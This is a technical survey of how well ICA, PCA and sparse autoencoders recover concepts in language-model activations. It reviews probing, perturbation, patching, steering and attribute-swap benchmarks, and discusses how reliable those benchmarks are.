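Sparse probing measures how concentrated the information about a concept is in a few components, so it is informative only when k is small. Suppose the activations are whitened, the coefficients are Gaussian, and "World" articles differ from an equal number of others by two standard deviations along one direction. A classifier that uses a single component along that direction gets 84% of the articles right. If the direction instead lies at equal angles to four components, a classifier that uses one of them gets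 only 69% right and needs all four to reach 84%. A full set of ICA components is a rotation of the whitened principal components, so a linear classifier that used all of them could do equally well with either method.

Liu and Han ran the test on eight datasets, using layers 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small and layers 12 and 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. Since PCA and ICA start from the same activations, ICA's advantage over PCA supports the idea that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to concepts than variance.

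They also tested ITDA, a method from *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) that builds an overcomplete dictionary without training a network. It goes through activations one at a time and uses matching pursuit to reconstruct each from the current dictionary. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds the activation itself to the dictionary. This takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, which made it practical for Llama-3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. ICA consistently beat ITDA at sparse probing. One likely reason is that every ITDA entry starts out as a complete activation, so it contains all the concepts that were active on that token.

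A public SAE has many more directions to choose from than ICA does. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE has about 16,000 entries, while ICA has at most 2,304 components, or 4,608 directions if the two ends of each component are counted separately. To check whether a smaller dictionary would help SAEs, Liu and Han tested reduced versions of a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of the same model. These did worse than ICA, so the size of the public SAEs doesn't explain their weaker results.

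Averaging over whole articles may favour ICA, though. Its coefficients include interference from other active concepts, and much of this averages out over a hundred tokens, so a test on single tokens would be harder.

Matching an SAE is also a modest achievement. Kantamneni and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) found that adding SAEs to a set of simpler classifiers didn't consistently improve on the best combination of the simpler ones. Someone who only wants to detect a labelled concept can train a classifier on the whole activation. Sparse probing is still useful because a concept concentrated in one component is easier to find and inspect.

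### Removing components and watching the probes

The second *SAEBench* test that Liu and Han used is targeted probe perturbation (TPP). It measures whether removing a few components destroys the information about one class while leaving the other classes alone:

1. Train a probe for each class that separates it from all the others.
2. For one target class, such as "World", find the N components most associated with it.
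3. Set these components' coefficients to zero and rebuild the activations.
4. Apply all the probes to the changed activations and record how far the accuracy of each one falls.
5. Subtract the average fall of the other probes from the fall of the target's probe.
6. Repeat for every class and average the results.

If removing 20 components lowers the accuracy of the "World" probe by 25 percentage points and that of the other probes by 5 on average, the score for "World" is 0.20. Removing all the components would give a score of about zero, because the accuracy of every probe would fall to chance.

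For ICA, step 3 uses the writing map. Liu and Han recombine the two ends of each component into one signed coefficient, then convert the changed coefficients back into an activation.

With a small or moderate number of components removed, ICA scored higher than public SAEs in all three models. The probe for the target concept lost accuracy quickly, while the probes for other concepts lost comparatively little. With many components removed, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes scored higher.

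Feature splitting may explain part of ICA's early lead. An SAE can divide the "World" class among separate entries for wars, elections and particular countries, so removing ten entries leaves many others that still identify the class. ICA has fewer components, and they are uncorrelated on the text used to fit them, so after both ends of one are removed, no linear combination of the rest can restore its coefficient. This lack of correlation helps only if a few components hold most of the information about the class, and principal components have it too. Running the perturbation test on PCA would have shown how much ICA's choice of directions adds, but Liu and Han didn't do this.

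ICA does worse relative to SAEs at large N because it runs out of components specific to the target. On their project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* (2026), Liu and Han point out that at N = 500, ICA has used up much more of its set than an SAE has. The 768 components of GPT-2 Small have 1,536 ends, so 500 is a third of them, compared with 3% of the entries in an SAE with 16,384. Removing a third of the ends inevitably damages the other classes.

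Liu and Han's TPP comparison also left out Matryoshka SAEs, which they compared with ICA only on sparse probing. Among the SAE types that *SAEBench* tested, Matryoshka SAEs did best on TPP at the usual levels of sparsity.

### How far to trust these scores

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin checked how reliable the tests are. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE was a public one with about 65,000 entries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The last column shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

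| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 entry | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 entries | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| TPP, 50 entries removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 entries removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 50 entries removed, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. ICA's advantage appears at such small and moderate numbers of removed entries. Liu and Han reduced the noise by averaging over layers and two datasets, but a small lead at these numbers would still be weak evidence that ICA is better.

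Averaging can remove noise, but Chanin also found signs that TPP measures the wrong thing. He scored SAEs repeatedly during training, and the scores with 50 or more entries removed fell as training went on. If those scores were right, training would make an SAE worse.

He then used SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, whose true directions are known. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 entries each and measured how closely their directions matched the planted ones. A good test should give higher scores to SAEs with better directions. As a control, he ran the tests on rarer planted concepts that he assumed the SAEs had no room to learn. For these concepts, the scores should be unrelated to the quality of the directions. The table gives the rank correlations.

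| Test | Concepts the SAEs could learn | Control concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 entry | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 4 entries | +0.76 | +0.23 |
| Sparse probing, 16 entries | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| TPP, 10 entries removed | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP, 100 entries removed | +0.46 | +0.75 |
| TPP, 500 entries removed | +0.60 | +0.71 |

Sparse probing worked roughly as it should. TPP scores were unrelated to quality when the test removed 10 entries, and they tracked quality better on the control concepts than on the concepts TPP was supposed to measure. Another *SAEBench* test, which is meant to remove a misleading correlation from a probe, ranked a dictionary made of the true directions below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at its standard setting.

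Chanin advises against both of these intervention tests. Liu and Han cite his warning and treat TPP as one piece of evidence among several. Chanin's audit covered only SAEs, so it doesn't show that ICA's lead is false, but that lead is much weaker evidence than the sparse-probing result.

Sparse probing also has limits, because inaccurate directions can get near-perfect scores. With 16 entries, almost every trained SAE in the artificial test detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin found that a newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, was more reliable. Running it on ICA would be a useful next step.

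### Patching activations to change a prediction

Even a reliable TPP score would measure the researcher's probes rather than the network. To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to look at its output.

Cunningham and colleagues found an entry in an early SAE that was active on certain apostrophes. Removing this entry from the activation lowered the prediction of "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in words such as "let's", more than that of any other token. This effect fits the entry's label and is much stronger evidence than the label alone.

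They also compared SAEs with PCA on a larger scale, using layer 11 of Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024-dimensional activations. The task was again indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. For each sentence, they wrote a second version with a different answer, for example by replacing "Bob" with "Vanessa". The test then worked as follows:

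1. Run the model on the second version and save the coefficients c̄ⱼ of all directions at every token.
2. Run it on the original and compute the coefficients cⱼ.
3. For a chosen set F of directions fⱼ, replace each activation x with x + Σ(c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, where the sum runs over the directions in F.
4. Let the model finish, and measure how far its predictions are from those for the second version.

For activation patching, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated search to order each method's directions, so that each additional patch usually brought the predictions closer to the target. The search therefore didn't have to start with PCA's largest components.

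Patching SAE directions reached a given closeness with fewer patches than patching principal components did, and it changed the activations less in total. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity.

PCA does better than SAEs when everything is patched. All 1,024 components together reproduce the second version's activations exactly, so the predictions match too. With an SAE, the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct stays unchanged, and the sparser SAEs ended further from the target. A researcher who wants to change one behaviour with a few edits will usually care more about the effect of the first few patches than about the result of patching everything.

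The experiment used 50 sentences from one task and didn't include ICA. It also doesn't show that each patched direction represents a single concept, because a direction that mixed "the name is Vanessa" with something irrelevant to these sentences would work just as well.

### Removing the components behind a fact

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, included ICA in a comparison of this kind. They studied how Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters recall facts, using feed-forward activations and a public dataset of factual prompts. For each fact, they selected the directions whose coefficients exceeded a fixed fraction of the largest coefficient, set those coefficients to zero and rebuilt the activation. They then measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer. They also scored how well a language model could predict each direction's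 activity.

In the 9-billion-parameter model, removing SAE directions cut the probability by about 78%. This was about 1.3 times the effect of the best alternative, ICA, which implies that ICA cut it by about 60%. PCA and random directions had smaller effects. The SAE scored about 0.64 on interpretability, twice ICA's score.

The ranking of ICA above PCA agrees with Liu and Han's probing results. The gap between ICA and the SAE is harder to interpret, because a threshold can select different numbers of directions for different methods, and removing more of the activation generally does more damage. A large fall in probability also doesn't show that the directions are specific to the fact, because removing a direction that the model needs for every sentence would lower the probability too. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount of the activation with each method and check that the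 model still predicts other facts correctly.

The ICA fit may have been poor too. Chen and colleagues fitted ICA on as much data as the SAEs, but their work came before Liu and Han's remedies for FastICA's convergence problems. Feed-forward activations also have more dimensions than the residual stream (9,216 instead of 2,304 in the smaller model).

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect a concept and how well they steer a model, which means adding the concept to its answers. It covered two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 72 training texts that contained it, written by a language model, and 72 that didn't. The detection tests included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

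Their PCA method took the activations of all tokens in the texts with the concept, subtracted the average and kept the first principal component. To steer the model, they added a multiple of this component to its activations while it answered a general instruction. Another language model then rated how strongly the answer expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

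The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the probability that a method scores a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
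| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

PCA detected concepts better than chance but much worse than a simple difference between averages. It did worse in the 9B model (0.56 and 0.62 in the two layers) than in the 2B model (0.71 in both). The method of Zou and colleagues, in the fifth row, did slightly better than ordinary PCA but had the same weakness.

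The concept was probably not the largest source of variation in the texts. Centring could also have removed a concept that was equally strong at every token, but Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they fitted PCA to a mix of texts with and without the concept. A component's sign is arbitrary, so unless someone sets it with labelled examples, some components will point away from the concept and score below 0.5.

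Detection and steering need separate tests. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but the worst in the table at steering. A probe learns a direction for detecting a concept, which can differ from the direction that adds the concept to the activations. Steering needs the latter, and the difference between the average activations with and without the concept estimates it.

These results are about the first component of a small dataset built around one concept. They don't show how well PCA or ICA would do if fitted to general text, with the best component then picked using labels. For SAEs, choosing the entry with labelled texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 in the table, though it didn't help steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure both to select SAE entries and to label them. Their SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA, a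 common way of fine-tuning a model with a small number of extra weights. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, LoRA had scored 0.615, nearly four times as high as SAEs. A bad steering score can therefore come from picking the wrong direction out of a good dictionary. Nobody seems to have tried a similar selection procedure on ICA components.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

Steering scores only partly reflect side effects. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured side effects directly by trying to change one attribute of an entity without changing its other attributes. They tested the language model Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

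To test whether the chosen components represent a city's continent, one takes the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces their values at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo" in another sentence. If the components represent the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". One then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the components represent *only* the continent, the answer should still be "French". The final score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others.

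PCA doesn't show which components represent the continent, so Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the continent from the components, with a penalty for using many of them. They then replaced the components that the classifier relied on. They did the same for an SAE. The table gives the scores in percent, on things and on prompts that weren't used to fit the methods.

| Method | New things | New prompts |
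|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions trained on the replacement task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA did no better than replacing the entire activation, which makes no attempt to separate attributes. The scoring also makes the SAE's result look better than it is, since both the SAE and PCA scored lower than leaving the activation unchanged would. That would preserve every other attribute and never change the target, so it would score about 50% if the model answers the original prompts correctly.

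The selection step may cause part of the problem. The classifier picks components that predict the continent, and a component can predict it because it represents the country or the language. Some attributes may also be impossible to separate completely. Even the methods trained on the replacement task couldn't fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude.

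RAVEL would be suitable for testing ICA but hasn't been used for this. Its combined score was among the most repeatable in Chanin's audit, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over five runs.

### Concepts nobody labelled

All these comparisons start from a list of concepts people can already name, such as news subjects, facts or the attributes of cities. Whether a method finds concepts that aren't on the list doesn't affect its score. If a network represents 16,000 concepts and a test covers 50, a method could do well on the test while missing nearly all the rest.

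The list of concepts can also favour one method. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE entries, so a concept that only ICA can find was unlikely to be included. They note that these labels tend to describe individual words and often miss more abstract concepts.

A component for an unlisted concept may even be mistaken for a component for a listed one. If most "World" articles in a dataset begin with the name of a foreign city, a component for "the article begins with a place name" will predict the "World" class well. Testing the component on articles from a different source would help reveal this mistake.

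Intervention can be used without any list of concepts:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and replace one component's coefficient with its value from a different text.
2. Measure how much the predictions of the next token change.
3. Make equally large changes along random directions and compare the effects.
4. If the component has a larger effect, look at which predictions changed most, and check whether they fit the label.

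The third step matters because any large enough change will disturb the model. For instance, removing GPT-2's first principal component would remove most of the massive activations, which might change the predictions a lot even if the component doesn't represent a concept.

A component may matter even if removing it has no measurable effect. The model may use it only in rare situations that the text didn't include, or only for tokens much later in the text. Another component may also carry the same information. If a later layer responds when either one is active, and both are, removing one changes nothing. Only removing both would show that the network uses them, and testing every pair of GPT-2 Small's 768 components would mean almost 295,000 tests in each layer.
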